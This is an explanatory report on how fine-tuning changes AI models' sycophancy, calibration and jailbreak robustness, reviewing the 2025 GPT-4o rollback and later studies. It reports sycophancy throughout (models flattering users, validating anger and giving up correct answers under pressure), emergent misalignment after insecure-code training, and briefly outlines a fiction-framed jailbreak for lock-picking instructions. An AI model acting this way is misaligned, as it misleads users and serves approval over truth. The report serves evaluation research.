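# Measuring sycophancy, calibration and jailbreak robustness together after fine-tuning

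## Fine-tuning and the three behaviours

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset or reward. AI companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into a chatbot and to adjust that chatbot between releases. Smaller developers use it to adapt somebody else's model to their own tasks. Sometimes it also changes behaviour that nobody meant to change. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The update made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it put agreeing with users and winning their approval ahead of its own best judgement. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

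### The GPT-4o update

The fullest account is OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model flattered users and, more seriously, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from the same week. The fault lay in the model itself. The newsletter Interconnects pointed out that OpenAI had shipped new weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as well as a new system prompt (the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation).

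OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In this kind of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the choice and weighting of signals affect how the model behaves. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users can also prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The post-mortem contains no experiment that isolates each change's effect on sycophancy, so the thumbs data is a plausible but unproven cause.

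This got through OpenAI's review. The offline evaluations, which run a new model on prepared datasets before release, covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In the A/B tests, where a small number of users try the new model, people seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged those tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which largely measure approval, and the new reward signal had trained the model to win approval. Learning to please people would improve a model's results on such tests, so the good result is weaker evidence than it looks.

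Some of the expert testers who talk with each new model before launch, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", did report that this one felt slightly off. They worried more about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, but no deployment evaluation tracked it, and research on related problems such as emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good metrics and launched. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that borrows the post-mortem's title, identified that decision as the biggest miss.

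By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about a day. Fortune noted that the behaviour also broke OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec explicitly rules out sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for it.

Afterwards the company promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and to treat problems of personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B metrics look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to introduce an opt-in "alpha" phase for users. Some of this is visible in the next major release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward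 in training. On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Resistance to jailbreaks hardly changed, and a single "safety" score would have obscured this difference between the two behaviours. On prompts about non-violent crime, the share of responses without unsafe content was 0.937 for GPT-4o and 0.934 for gpt-5-main.

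Less has been published since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August 2026 update of ChatGPT's default models, has headings for jailbreaks, mental health and hallucinations but none for sycophancy, though OpenAI may still test for it internally. In the same card, offline and live tests disagree in the other direction. On simulated conversations about self-harm, the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 against its predecessor's 0.967, a statistically significant drop, but online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity.

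### The forms of fine-tuning

In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue a passage but is an unreliable assistant. Fine-tuning is any later training, whether by the developer on the base model or by an outside firm on the finished product.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good answers to example prompts. Preference training uses comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict those picks, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning on checkable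 answers gives a reward when a program confirms the result, for instance that a sum is right or that code passes its tests.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), unlike the methods above, specifies which weights to train. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called the adapter, so fine-tuning needs less memory and computing power. Developers can combine it with any of those methods.

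*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at successive stages of training in three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu. Most of it appeared to come from pretraining and SFT, with preference training in a secondary role. Much of the research literature instead attributes sycophancy to preference training, as the GPT-4o case seems to suggest. The paper's results don't rule out the thumbs data as a cause in that case, since it was a specific reward in one company's training mix. But a developer who runs only SFT, on harmless examples, can't assume that this training doesn't contribute to sycophancy.

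### Three behaviours

Sycophancy, in its simplest form, is giving up a correct answer under social pressure. For example, a user asks a chatbot whether carbon dioxide is the main driver of recent climate change, and it correctly says yes. The user replies "I don't think that's right" without offering an argument, and the chatbot backs down.

Sycophancy remains common. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes a test by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers challenged correct climate answers from 15 models, first with plain disagreement, then with claimed expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and about eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. Lack of knowledge explains little of this, since the models had answered 90% of neutral questions correctly, according to Kitson (2026) in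 *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*. Illingworth (2026) notes in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the study's report names only two of the 15 models and gives no results for individual models. That omission matters to anyone choosing a model. In Illingworth's own small test, 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only one of the three changed its answers under pressure.

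*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) provides broader evidence from 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. It measured the balance of considerations that each model offered to someone already leaning towards one choice. All 102 gave more support than opposition, and newer models were on average neither better nor worse than older ones.

The second behaviour, poor calibration, is a mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It can occur without any pressure from the user. For example, a traveller asks when the last ferry leaves, and the chatbot gives a wrong time as firmly as it would name the capital of France. Nothing in the answer suggests that the traveller should check it. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines good calibration in plain words: when a well-calibrated model puts its confidence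 at 80%, it is right roughly 80% of the time. A model that gets half its answers wrong is still well calibrated if it puts its confidence at 50% each time, although it is not very useful.

The third behaviour, jailbreak robustness, is a model's ability to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts built to make it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. For example, a chatbot might decline to explain how to break into a neighbour's flat, but supply working instructions as dialogue when the user asks for a crime novel scene in which an old burglar teaches an apprentice to open the same kind of lock. A model can refuse every plainly worded harmful request and still comply with a thinly disguised one, so developers can't learn all they need to know by testing plain requests alone.

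Researchers can measure sycophancy, calibration and jailbreak robustness separately. Sycophancy and jailbreaks are somewhat alike, since in both a user talks the model out of its first response, whether to get it to agree with climate scepticism or to help with a burglary. Despite this similarity, researchers need experiments to find out whether fine-tuning that changes one behaviour also changes another.

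### Who fine-tunes, and what they check

Few of the people who fine-tune models have OpenAI's resources. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, describe fine-tuning for a particular field or task as routine for ordinary users. Many of the resulting models are shared on Hugging Face, the main public platform for downloading models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) draws on a census of small models on the platform, with one to two billion weights each. Its selection includes models fine-tuned for writing code, calling software functions and security work, and some whose makers had deliberately removed refusals. Only some of the model cards, the descriptions that accompany the downloads, include safety notes. An organisation that downloads such a model knows only part of how it was trained when deciding whether to deploy it.

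Task accuracy is often the only check because the data for it already exists. A firm that fine-tunes a model to sort insurance claims has a file of old claims labelled with the right category, so it can test accuracy with little extra work. That file contains no jailbreaks or users who argue back. The firm may also suppose that a large company's safety tests of the original model still apply, but they may not, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data contains nothing harmful. Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware of this effect.

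Researchers who do test safety after fine-tuning find it hard to measure reliably. Fraser and colleagues found that safety evaluation results varied surprisingly when they made seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) points out that fine-tuned models sometimes produce incoherent text, and that automated judgements of whether such text is safe become unreliable. Accuracy scores are much easier to trust, which gives researchers another reason to measure only accuracy.

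### Drift and accuracy parity

Behavioural drift is an unintended change in behaviour from the starting model, which is the model before the fine-tuning under study. The rise in sycophancy in the April 2025 update was drift because nobody wanted it, but the fall in GPT-5 was not, because OpenAI had trained for it.

If the insurance firm began with an instruction-tuned chatbot, it should compare its own version with that chatbot. A comparison with the raw base model would mix the firm's changes with the original developer's earlier changes. *Safety Direction Adapter* accordingly evaluates its fine-tunes in two model families, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, each with a matching instruction-tuned original.

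Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings, including one by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on computer code with security holes and got misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. The same code had little effect when it was presented as teaching material. Dickson repeated the insecure-code training on nine open models and found misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. That is about a tenfold rise, but the rate is still low enough that a check of a hundred answers could easily miss it.

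Fine-tuning can do harm even when the training data is benign. The same review includes a finding that long fine-tuning on benign instruction data weakened models' resistance to sycophancy. *Objective Matters* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, then measured its agreement with statements typical of the "Dark Triad" personality traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). Agreement rose most under SFT, and at larger amounts of training it stayed lower under a method that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Both methods used the same maths problems, so the training method, as well as the data, affects drift.

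A fine-tuned model has accuracy parity with its comparison model, usually the model it started from, when the two score about the same on a named accuracy benchmark. The benchmark needs to be named because models that are level on school maths may differ on medicine or law. The GPT-4o update is only a suggestive case of behaviour drifting while accuracy stays level, because OpenAI published no benchmark scores comparing the new version with the old and said only that offline evaluations had generally looked good. Firmer evidence has to come from experiments that measure accuracy and behaviour on the same pair of models. Researchers at Oxford ran one of the best known, in which they trained models to be warmer.

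## Why equal accuracy does not imply equal behaviour

Experiments like the Oxford one can show that behaviour sometimes drifts while accuracy stays level. There is also a general argument for expecting this, which doesn't depend on any single experiment:

1. A benchmark score constrains a model's behaviour only on the kind of input that the benchmark samples.
2. Many different models can get the same score.
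3. Fine-tuning picks one of those models by criteria that usually have nothing to do with sycophancy, calibration or refusal.
4. A level score is therefore weak evidence that those behaviours have stayed the same.

If accuracy is unchanged after fine-tuning, severe damage to the model's general ability is unlikely, because such damage would usually lower the score. Smaller or more selective changes are harder to rule out.

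### What a score leaves open

An accuracy benchmark is a set of questions with known answers, and the score is the share a model gets right. A model that scores 80% on 1,000 questions should do about as well on new questions from the same source, give or take 2.5 percentage points of sampling error. This estimate applies only to the model's average accuracy on questions from that source.

Suppose a starting model and its fine-tuned version both score 80% on the same 1,000 questions, so each gets 200 wrong. If they miss the same 200, they don't differ in correctness on any question. If their mistakes don't overlap at all, each model is right on the 200 questions the other misses, so they differ in correctness on 400. If their mistakes were independent, the expected number would be 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 320. The maximum possible difference shrinks as accuracy rises, and at 95% it is 100 questions.

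Accuracy scoring ignores confidence, so models with equal accuracy can differ in calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by their size. It can't be smaller than the gap between overall mean confidence and overall accuracy, because overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another in the overall means but not in the ECE. A model with 80% accuracy and 97% mean confidence therefore has an ECE of at least 0.97 − 0.80 = 0.17. With the same accuracy and a mean confidence of 80%, the ECE can be zero, as it is if the model gives every answer 80% confidence. But if the model is 100% confident in half its answers and 60% confident in the rest, and gets 80% right in each half, its mean confidence is still 80% and its ECE is 0.20.

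If a test contains no harmful requests, a model that refuses all such requests and a model that refuses none can give identical answers to every question. Similarly, a sycophantic model and a non-sycophantic one can give identical answers if no question includes a user's opinion and no user disputes the model's answer.

### Many models, one score

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the second step its usual name. They called a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the kind they trained on. Two linear equations with three unknowns are underspecified in the same sense. If they have a solution, they have many, and the equations give no reason to choose one over another.

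To test this, the researchers trained models that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the initial values of new weights. They pretrained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times for each task. On a pronoun task, all 100 models had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then measured how closely each model's gender associations for professions tracked the actual share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and a model's accuracy barely predicted where in that range it fell.

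That range reflects both pretraining and fine-tuning, but a medical example isolates the effect of fine-tuning. The team trained ten classifiers to detect eye disease in retinal photographs, varying only the random initialisation at the fine-tuning stage. Two of them had nearly identical calibration curves on the four camera types in the training data but markedly different ones on a fifth type that neither had seen, so a calibration check on images from the familiar cameras would also have missed the difference.

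Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compressed language models, mainly by storing the weights at lower precision. Across six compression schemes and seven tests, accuracy stayed within about two points of the original, but in the worst case 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The researchers call these changes "flips". They occur without any pressure from a user, unlike the flips counted in the flip rate that measures sycophancy.

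Gains and losses in correct answers cancel surprisingly closely, given that a multiple-choice question has several wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explained this by the margin between the probabilities of a model's top two options. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Small disturbances therefore change wrong answers more easily than right ones. One 4-bit quantization scheme changed 5.0% of this model's correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones, and some of the incorrect answers became correct.

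Both studies are now old, and neither fine-tuned a modern chatbot. Developers also compress a model hoping to preserve its behaviour, whereas they fine-tune it to change something. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) came closer by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, accuracy averaged 85% and barely varied between seeds, but two runs disagreed on 5% of items on average. On a word-meaning task with 68% accuracy, they disagreed on 21%. Disagreement reached 32% on COPA, a small test of causal reasoning, but accuracy there also varied a good deal between seeds, so it is a poor example of equal accuracy.

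Changes in individual answers from one model version to the next are known in industry as churn, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that they can needlessly disrupt systems built around the earlier model. Changing only the prompt can also cause churn. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracks individual answers through successive prompt revisions, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones and leave overall accuracy almost unchanged.

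### What fine-tuning selects for

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the example answers. If those answers are insurance categories, the training objective does not cover how the model responds to a user who objects. Training criteria do sometimes cover such behaviours. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for low sycophancy, and its use of thumbs-up feedback to train GPT-4o may have rewarded sycophancy. In ordinary fine-tuning, though, incidental settings can change these behaviours substantially.

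In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors. Their method, FINCH, uses the same data and objective as ordinary SFT but takes smaller training steps on batches that the model currently predicts badly. They compared it with several alternatives, including L2 regularisation, which penalises moving the weights away from their starting values. The last three columns give changes from the starting model, in points.

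| Method | Accuracy on author questions | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −19.6 | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| L2 regularisation | 83.5% | −14.3 | −12.0 | +13.6 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −9.2 | −16.4 | +14.9 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −0.8 | −2.6 | +9.1 |

TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The Brier score, measured on the same questions, is the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and whether it was right. A developer who tested only the author questions would have seen four nearly equivalent models. Also running MMLU would have revealed the damage from ordinary SFT, so most of this table shows the danger of a narrow benchmark rather than of accuracy scores in general. But FINCH's MMLU score hardly moved, while its Brier score got 9.1 points worse. The Brier score partly reflects accuracy, but FINCH's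 2.6-point fall on TruthfulQA seems too small to explain all of that change.

An unchanged accuracy score is strong evidence of unchanged behaviour only if that score would have been much less likely had the behaviour changed. Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy would stay the same 95% of the time if sycophancy hadn't changed and 80% of the time if it had. Someone who started at even odds should then raise their probability of "no change" from 50% to 54%. The true figures will vary, but the two probabilities may well be close if the benchmark doesn't test the behaviour in question.

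### If safety tracks capability

One objection is that accuracy and safety are more closely related than they appear here. If more capable models are reliably better calibrated, less sycophantic and harder to jailbreak, then equally capable models should be about equally safe.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks track general capability. It combined results from a dozen capability benchmarks into one score per model, using the single dimension along which the models differed most, and correlated that score with safety benchmark results. Some safety benchmarks measured nearly the same thing as the capability score. Among chat models, the correlation for TruthfulQA was 0.81. For calibration, the paper used MMLU accuracy instead of the combined score. The Brier score tracked accuracy almost perfectly, because high accuracy by itself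 removes most of the error it measures, but root-mean-square calibration error, a close relative of ECE, hardly tracked accuracy. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and jailbreaks.

Later studies of sycophancy mostly found the opposite. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested whether eleven models would produce proofs of false statements, and *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured how models respond to users' opinions. In both, stronger models tended to be less sycophantic. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak link between jailbreak robustness and knowledge scores. In the table below, a positive number means that more capable or more accurate models behaved better. The two later sycophancy studies correlated accuracy with sycophancy rather than with its absence, so the table reverses the signs of their published figures.

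| Behaviour | Source | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, root-mean-square error | Ren and colleagues | +0.20 |
| Calibration, Brier score | Ren and colleagues | +0.96 |
| Sycophancy | Ren and colleagues | −0.67 |
| Sycophancy | *BrokenMath* | +0.68 |
| Sycophancy | *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* | +0.73 |
| Jailbreaks, three kinds of attack | Ren and colleagues | −0.28 to −0.43 |
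| Jailbreaks, 21 models | Wang and colleagues | +0.08 |
| Jailbreaks, 41 models | Wang and colleagues | +0.34 |

The reversal on sycophancy may reflect newer models, different tests or both. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) also found less sycophancy in more capable models, in a sample of 12 models. But in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave in to pressure more often than GPT-4.1 (18% against 13%), and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* detected no significant trend among models released since 2024. As long as studies disagree even about the direction of the relationship, inferring a model's sycophancy from its accuracy would be unwise.

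Even if the correlation were stable, models with equal accuracy could differ widely, because a correlation of 0.73 accounts for about half the variance between models (0.73² ≈ 0.53). These correlations also compare separately developed models, often of different sizes, whereas a developer who fine-tunes needs to know how one model changes. In the results from Prashant and colleagues, LoRA lost less than L2 regularisation on MMLU but more on TruthfulQA, even though TruthfulQA follows general capability closely across chat models. So the objection holds for tests that mostly measure knowledge, but it gives little reason to skip tests of sycophancy or jailbreaks.

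### If the update is small

Fine-tuning that barely changes a model can change its behaviour only a little, whatever the benchmark covers. Researchers often measure the size of the change as KL divergence, which is a measure of how much two models' probabilities for the next piece of text differ. If it were zero on every possible input, the two models would behave identically.

*RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much a model forgets of its earlier abilities. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites an R² of 0.96 for this result. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets (an R² of about 0.27).

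Forgetting here means lost performance on other tasks, so neither result shows whether a small KL also limits sycophancy. Like accuracy, KL also depends on which prompts are sampled. KL measured on insurance claims doesn't show how the model's behaviour on jailbreaks changed, and an average of 0.01 over 1,000 prompts could come from a KL of 1 on ten prompts and zero on the rest. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed models with their originals and found that the same KL corresponded to fewer changed decisions on school maths problems than on ordinary text.

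Methods that sound restrictive may not keep the change small. LoRA and L2 regularisation worsened the Brier score about as much as ordinary SFT. Training with a very low learning rate limited the MMLU loss to 3.2 points, but accuracy on the author questions rose only from 53.5% to 65.8%. Small updates do reduce drift, but often because the model learns less.

### Safety scores have the same weakness

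The same argument applies to measures other than accuracy. A developer who measures only refusal of plainly harmful requests learns little about sycophancy or calibration, and a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues found a real example in R-Judge, a test in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Always answering "unsafe" gets 0.690 on its main measure, a higher score than five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

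Even for a single behaviour, results depend on the choice of test. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 open models on every combination of prompts and scoring methods from five harm benchmarks. In one set of responses, 97% were unsafe under one scoring method and about 12% under another. The three models whose safety rankings varied most had all been fine-tuned for medicine or finance, and one finance model's rank spanned nine of the 13 positions. A single safety benchmark is therefore least dependable for the kind of fine-tuned model this report covers.

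## Sycophancy: how far a user moves the answer

Sycophancy scores depend on the choice of test at least as much as safety scores do, because the word covers several behaviours. Suppose a user asks whether Lake Superior or Lake Victoria has the larger surface area. The correct answer is Superior. If the user adds "I think it's Victoria" and the chatbot answers "Victoria", it has deferred to a claim in the prompt. If it answers "Superior" and then switches when the user objects, it has capitulated. A chatbot can also be sycophantic when there is no right answer, as when it echoes a user's politics, praises a weak poem or reassures someone who has behaved badly.

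### Why one score misleads

These behaviours can move in opposite directions during training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested the base and final versions of its models in three ways. The first test measures how often a model drops a correct maths or medical answer after a rebuttal. The second measures how often it sides with the user's political, philosophical or research opinions, where 50% would be neutral. The third, for social sycophancy, measures how often it validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable framing. The table gives percentages for the base model, then the final one.

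| Model | Drops a correct answer | Sides with the user's opinion | Social sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 → 42.6 | 71.4 → 91.7 | 41.2 → 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 → 67.9 | 71.6 → 93.5 | 52.9 → 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 → 45.7 | 72.1 → 93.5 | 47.5 → 74.0 |

Averaging the three scores for Tülu 3 gives a rise from about 60% to 71%, which hides the fall in dropped answers.

A single score also makes comparisons between finished models unreliable. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven leading closed models on short moral scenarios. After the model gave its verdict, the user either stated the opposite opinion or disputed the verdict without offering another. Different wordings of the opinion ranked the models in much the same order (average correlation 0.82), as did different wordings of the dispute (0.88). But the rankings from opinions and the rankings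 from disputes were almost uncorrelated (average −0.01). A fairly confident opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13, whereas a hedged dispute moved them by 5 and 22 points respectively. The two rankings were more similar when the models had to answer yes or no instead of replying freely, so the difference between them depends partly on the answer format.

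There is also some evidence that models process a suggested answer differently from a general challenge. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to later text. When the user named an answer, certain heads carried that answer forward. When the user asked a general "Are you sure?", a largely different set of heads was involved, several of which appeared to suppress the model's original correct answer. If the two responses do depend on largely different heads, fine-tuning could plausibly change one without changing the other.

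Flattery and excessive validation are harder to score because kindness can look similar. In a validation study, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people's ratings of a chatbot's sycophancy rose with their ratings of its empathy and agreeableness. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a stricter definition, which they have tried on only 48 items. Under it, a reply is sycophantic only if the user has signalled a belief, preference or self-image, the reply shifts towards it, and that shift makes the reply less truthful, less critical or less complete. Sympathy alone does not meet the last condition, nor does changing an answer in response to good evidence.

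### Gap, push and flip

When a question has a right answer, deference can be measured more exactly than with a flip rate, which combines how strongly the user's claim influences the model with how firmly the model held its answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the two by showing a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once alone and once after a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". Instead of a written reply, they use the probability that the model assigns to each option letter at the point where its answer would begin.

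Call the model's answer to the bare question its own answer. Using natural logarithms, the quantities are:

- gap before = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer), from the bare question
- gap after = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer), from the prompt with the suggestion
- push = gap before − gap after

To measure sycophancy, the researchers use questions that the model gets right unaided and suggest a wrong answer. The model's firmness is the gap between its original answer and the suggested one before the suggestion is made, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that gap. A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the most probable one. This requires a push at least as large as the original gap, but a push that large doesn't guarantee a flip, because a third option can occasionally overtake both.

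In the following invented example, fine-tuning makes a model firmer and also more responsive to the user.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gap before the suggestion | 1.0 (odds of 2.7 to 1) | 3.0 (odds of 20 to 1) |
| Push | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Gap after the suggestion | −0.5 (odds of 0.6 to 1) | 1.0 (odds of 2.7 to 1) |
| Result | The answer flips | The answer holds |

On this question, the user's suggestion multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by 4.5 before fine-tuning and by 7.4 afterwards. If every question behaved this way, the flip rate would fall from 100% to zero even though the user's influence had grown.

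Log-odds are a better measure than probability of how much weight the model gives to the user's word. Probabilities near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so the same evidence shifts them less, whereas in ordinary Bayesian updating it multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever they start. With only two options, the probability of the right answer fell 35 points before fine-tuning (from 73% to 38%) and 22 points after (from 95% to 73%), but the smaller drop does not by itself show that the model gave the user's word less weight. The flip rate still matters to a user who sees only the final answer.

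Yao and colleagues sorted each model's correctly answered questions into five groups by firmness and compared flips at equal gaps, to make the comparison between models fair. Across the groups, the push varied by at most a factor of two or three, while the gap grew several-fold. So most of the difference in a model's flip rate between loosely and firmly held answers came from firmness.

### What each training stage adds

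The main experiment covered 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, from five lineages of models with seven to eight billion parameters: OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each lineage ran from a base model to a released chatbot, and OLMo-2 and Tülu 3 also had checkpoints after SFT and DPO. The four datasets were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science), TruthfulQA and a question set from earlier sycophancy research. Each question had 81 versions, one without a suggestion and two for each of 40 suggestion sentences, which named the right answer in one version and a wrong answer in the other.

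The base models already showed deference. They gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as nearly always wrong, and more to a user who insisted than to one who hedged. Yao and colleagues checked ten such comparisons in each lineage on each dataset, and the direction matched between base model and released chatbot in 196 of 200 cases. But the effect in base models was modest. Mentioning a letter ("One of the listed options is B") moved their answers at least half as far as a professor's endorsement did. On MMLU, endorsement by a professor or the user added only about one unit of log-odds beyond the effect of a mention. It added two to four units in the released OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral chatbots, while the Llama 3.1 lineage changed little between base model and chatbot.

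Post-training (all the training after the base model) also multiplied firmness by two to twenty, depending on the lineage and dataset. Size mattered much less. On plain text prompts, the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model was less firm than the 8-billion chatbot. MMLU accuracy rose by at most three points between base and release, so confidence grew far more than accuracy, which also matters for calibration. Released chatbots flipped less often than their base models on single prompts because they were firmer, even though the user's claim pushed them at least as much.

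In conversation, however, the base models mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". They gave up at most 20% of the answers in any firmness group, except for Qwen2.5 on its less firmly held answers, and almost none in the firmest group. The released chatbots gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. This tendency to give up correct answers had appeared by the end of SFT. In Tülu 3 it was worst at that stage and DPO reduced it, but in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage.

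Naming an alternative answer had a much larger effect. When the original question included "I think the answer is B", post-trained models flipped between 12% and 52% of their correct answers. When the user said it in reply to an answer the model had already given, they flipped between 61% and 100%. OLMo-2 changed all of its firmest answers after each stage of post-training, while Qwen2.5's chatbot changed only about a quarter of its own. High firmness can therefore protect an answer when the suggestion is in the original question but not when it comes in a later reply.

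The claim that capitulation arises in post-training is less secure than it looks from these numbers. OLMo-2's base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, which left only three base models to measure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that base models often dropped their answers, but its rebuttals included arguments and citations, and a judge model had to interpret free text that was sometimes malformed. A larger challenge comes from *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), which measured 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. In most lineages, both deference and capitulation appeared before post-training, which then increased or decreased them. The effect of an opposing opinion on the model typically rose or fell by 11 points between the base and final checkpoints.

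Some of this disagreement probably comes from the set-up. Huang and Cai supplied the model's first verdict themselves, so the models were defending a verdict they might never have given, and the questions were mainly moral. The term "base model" is also imprecise. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points during mid-training, a late phase of pretraining, when the developers added instruction-style data. In Apertus 8B it stayed low until SFT. A developer therefore can't infer a starting model's sycophancy from its training stage, and needs to measure it.

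Huang and Cai also found that models with similar averages yield on different questions. For Tülu 3 70B, the checkpoint just before release identified, with 90% precision, the questions on which the final model yielded most. A sibling model from the same base reached 50%. A sycophancy average, like an accuracy score, can therefore stay the same while results on individual questions change.

### Instability and justified changes of mind

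Some models change their answers whatever the user says. Huang and Cai tested for this with a neutral remark: "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening". OLMo-3 7B, at the end of its first pretraining stage, abandoned its verdict 46% of the time after that remark. An opposing opinion added 24 points, for a total of about 70%. Without the neutral remark for comparison, the whole 70% would have been attributed to sycophancy.

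Huang and Cai's measure of deference handles instability differently, by comparing the model's answers when the user states one verdict with its answers when the user states the other. A model that is only unstable will give similar answers in both cases, while one that follows the user will shift toward the verdict the user states.

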